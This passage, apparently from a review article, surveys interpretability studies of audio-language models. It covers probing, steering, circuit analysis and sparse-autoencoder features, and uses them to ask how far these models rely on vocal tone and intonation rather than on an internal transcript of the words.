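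The other three results on questions are less convincing. A linear probe extracted only 0.23 to 0.41 bits of a possible 1 bit from those models' states, with wide margins of error. A model with such unreliable information can't match one that only has to repeat a written cue, so missing information may explain some of the shortfall. One of the three sentence pairs also differs in a word ("We live in Ealing" and "You live in Ealing?"), so a probe could use that difference instead of intonation.

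### Pushing the answer with a single edit

To test whether the states they had read affect the answer, Peng and Nuchged edited them. They took the average state for angry recordings, μ₊, and the average for neutral ones, μ₋, and added a multiple of the difference to the state at the answer position, in the one layer where the lens worked best:

h(new) = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

Without the edit, Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 36.6% of the angry CREMA-D recordings when choosing between angry and neutral. It recognised 75.9% with α = 1 and all of them with α = 2. The equivalent edit reached 100% in 15 of 18 tests across the four models.

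The edit pushes every recording towards "angry", so these figures do not mean that it repaired the models' judgement. A model that always answered "angry" would also recognise 100% of the angry recordings. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that after the edit, the models also labelled some recordings from the other category "angry".

They also swapped whole states between recordings with the same words and a different tone, which avoids artificial vectors. The odds moved towards the other recording's category in all 36 comparisons. They tried the same swap at the first layer on two of the models, and it had almost no effect. But the successful swaps were in late layers, such as layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni, where the state is already close to an answer. These swaps show that tone can change the answer from there, but not why it has so little influence in normal use.

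Adding up to eight times the average difference never made DeSTA2.5-Audio answer "question", but swapping in the state from a real question multiplied the odds of that answer by more than 1,000. The average difference may therefore miss much of what the model uses to represent a question.

### When the words and the voice disagree

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions about emotion. Some recordings have neutral words, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in an emotional voice. In others, the words and the voice agree, or they conflict, as in sarcasm. Others have no words, only sounds such as laughter and sighs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the recording alone.

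| Recording | Always choosing the most common answer | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 16.9 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 34.9 |
| Words and voice agree | 26.5 | 36.6 | 42.4 | 37.6 |
| Words and voice conflict | 39.0 | 38.5 | 37.4 | 36.9 |
| No words | 32.6 | 22.7 | 21.0 | 15.7 |

A transcript of neutral words gives no clue to the speaker's emotion, so these three models must have used the voice to some extent. They also answered "neutral" far too often. Adding a written transcript to the recording lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score from 34.0% to 19.8%, perhaps because the model gave the neutral words more weight than the voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 34.9% to 41.7%.

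The models labeled most of the conflicting recordings as ridicule or frustration, whatever the speaker's emotion. Chen and colleagues infer that the models detect the conflict but cannot interpret it. That is possible, but the results give it little support, since always choosing the most common answer would have scored about as well.

*When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026), a study of English and Mandarin sarcasm, suggests that models use the voice but rely on the wrong features of it. Adding the voice made two models label more sincere sentences as sarcastic without catching more of the sarcastic ones. The models seemed to associate sarcasm with high pitch and irregular pauses, neither of which marked real sarcasm in the two languages. Changing only the pitch level and pauses of recordings made the models misjudge up to 60% of sincere sentences, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview followed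 the same pattern.

### When a recording contradicts a written text

Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, gave Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox a recording and a text that stated different facts, and had the models choose between them. For example, one might state that a map shows closed stations in normal font, and the other that it shows open stations that way. When the text came after the recording, Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time. When the recording came last, the model followed each about equally often. Ultravox favoured the text in both orders, following it 56–66% of the time.

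The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that matter for written facts and for spoken ones. They estimated how much each attention unit and MLP neuron affected the answer, and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's original performance. They call this set a circuit. Replacing the text circuit's activity at the written words with its average raised the share of cases in which Qwen2-Audio followed the recording from 33–44% to 67–85%, depending on the type of fact. Ultravox's share rose to 81–95%.

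Cho and colleagues conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses intact information from the audio. Their experiment is better evidence that the information is intact than that the text circuit suppresses it. The models had to choose between two answers, so damaging the evidence for one favours the other. A model that gave text more weight than audio would show the same result.

Cho and colleagues also copied the states at the audio positions from later layers into earlier ones, so that the model would process the speech further. Averaged over eight languages, this raised the share of answers that followed the recording from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox. The target was 50%, since neither source was more reliable. They tested only words, not emotion or prosody.

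Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, tried to increase the influence of audio in general. Attention in each layer consists of parallel units called heads, and Qwen2-Audio has 1,024 of them. The method has four steps:

1. For each head, measure what share of its attention goes to the audio at the last position of the prompt.
2. On a separate set of questions, correlate that share with whether the model answered correctly, and keep the 20 heads with the strongest correlation, positive or negative.
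3. Run each test question twice, with the real audio and with silence, and subtract the hidden states in the layers that contain those heads.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the model's final hidden state.

On 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy rose from 49.2% to 57.3%, and a related model, R1-AQA, improved from 64.5% to 69.4%. The choice of heads mattered, since the same procedure with 20 randomly chosen heads raised accuracy by only about 2 points in each model. Adjusting the chosen heads' own outputs instead of their layers gave a smaller gain, about 5 points in Qwen2-Audio.

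Qwen2-Audio gained most on speech, from 42.0% to 56.1%. But subtracting silence isolates everything in the recording, including the words, and Glazer and colleagues do not separate questions about what a speaker said from questions about how they said it. The gain therefore shows that the model was underusing the audio, but not that it was underusing the voice in particular.

### Which features can researchers name?

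Sparse autoencoders might show whether a model has separate features for a sentence's tone and for its meaning. Faisal and colleagues trained them on three layers of Qwen2-Audio's language model, using about 108,000 captioned sound clips and 10,000 clips of emotional speech. They named each feature by asking a model for the "sound-related concept" shared by the captions of that feature's four most representative clips.

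Expert listeners rated 50 of the feature names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names given to the model's raw neurons. Steering the features changed the model's answers about the speaker. Raising a feature linked to happiness changed the answer to "happy" for 75% of neutral recordings and 68% of sad ones. Steering changed the answer about the speaker's gender from female to male in 61% of cases.

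These features concern sounds, emotions and the speaker. None of the published tests covers a feature for what a sentence asserts, and the method would be unlikely to find one because it gives little weight to a response to a single word or fact. It ranks clips by a feature's average strength multiplied by the share of positions where the feature is active. A feature active at strength 1 throughout a clip scores 1, while one active at strength 10 in only two of 50 positions scores 0.4 × 0.04, or 0.016. Faisal and colleagues also used a network that matches sounds with captions to keep the features whose clips were most alike, and checked the features' names against a collection of labelled sounds.

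Peng and Nuchged used sparse autoencoders to find features that affect answers about tone. In each test, between 33 and 102 of more than 24,000 features accounted for 95% of the estimated effect. The leading features for emotion often correlated with loudness, with absolute correlations of up to 0.73. Those for questions correlated only weakly with the slope of the pitch, at about 0.3. These features, too, describe how a sentence sounds. Better evidence about sentence meaning would be a feature that combined the words "He is on the lilo" with a rising pitch to represent a question about where he is.

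### What is left of the internal transcript?

Speech models can recognise some emotion in "It's eleven o'clock", which they could not do from the words alone. Pitch and loudness can still be read from the hidden states that Billa probed. Fan and colleagues also found that Qwen3-Omni's middle layers represent speakers' roles and emotions that the model's written captions leave out.

Question intonation is weaker evidence against an internal transcript than stress or emotion, because a transcript can include question marks but has no standard punctuation for the other two. Whisper writes question marks, and Peng and Nuchged count "?" among the tokens that stand for "question". Their results on questions would look much the same if the model had only transcribed the sentence internally with the right punctuation.

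Models may not process even spoken words exactly as they process written ones. Cho and colleagues swapped the text and audio circuits at different positions. At the positions of the question and the answer, either circuit could replace the other. At the positions that hold the facts, the swap reduced performance to nearly chance. If a model first turned speech into text and then treated it as text, the swap should have worked there too. However, a spoken sentence takes up more positions than a written one, so the circuits could not be matched position by position.

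The evidence fits a looser version of the transcript view, in which the model builds something close to text and also carries information about the voice, but gives that information little weight. Training may explain this. Ultravox learns to match the outputs of a text model that reads only a transcript, and the transcript of "Great work" is the same whether the speaker is sincere or sarcastic. Copying those outputs gives a speech model no reason to respond to tone, and may teach it to ignore tone. Yosha and colleagues' gain with a frozen encoder suggests that training on examples where the voice changes the right answer can make a model use information it already receives.
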